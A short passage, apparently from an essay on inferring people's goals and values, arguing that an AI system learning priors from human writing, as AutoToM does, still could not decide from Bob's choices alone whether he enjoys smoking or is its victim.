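An AI system could acquire the shared priors from human writing, as AutoToM does when it uses a language model to propose goals. It would then give the anti-rational reading of Ana as little weight as most people do. But human writing contains both views of Bob, as someone who enjoys smoking and as its victim. The system would still need a way to decide between them, and Bob's choices can't provide one.
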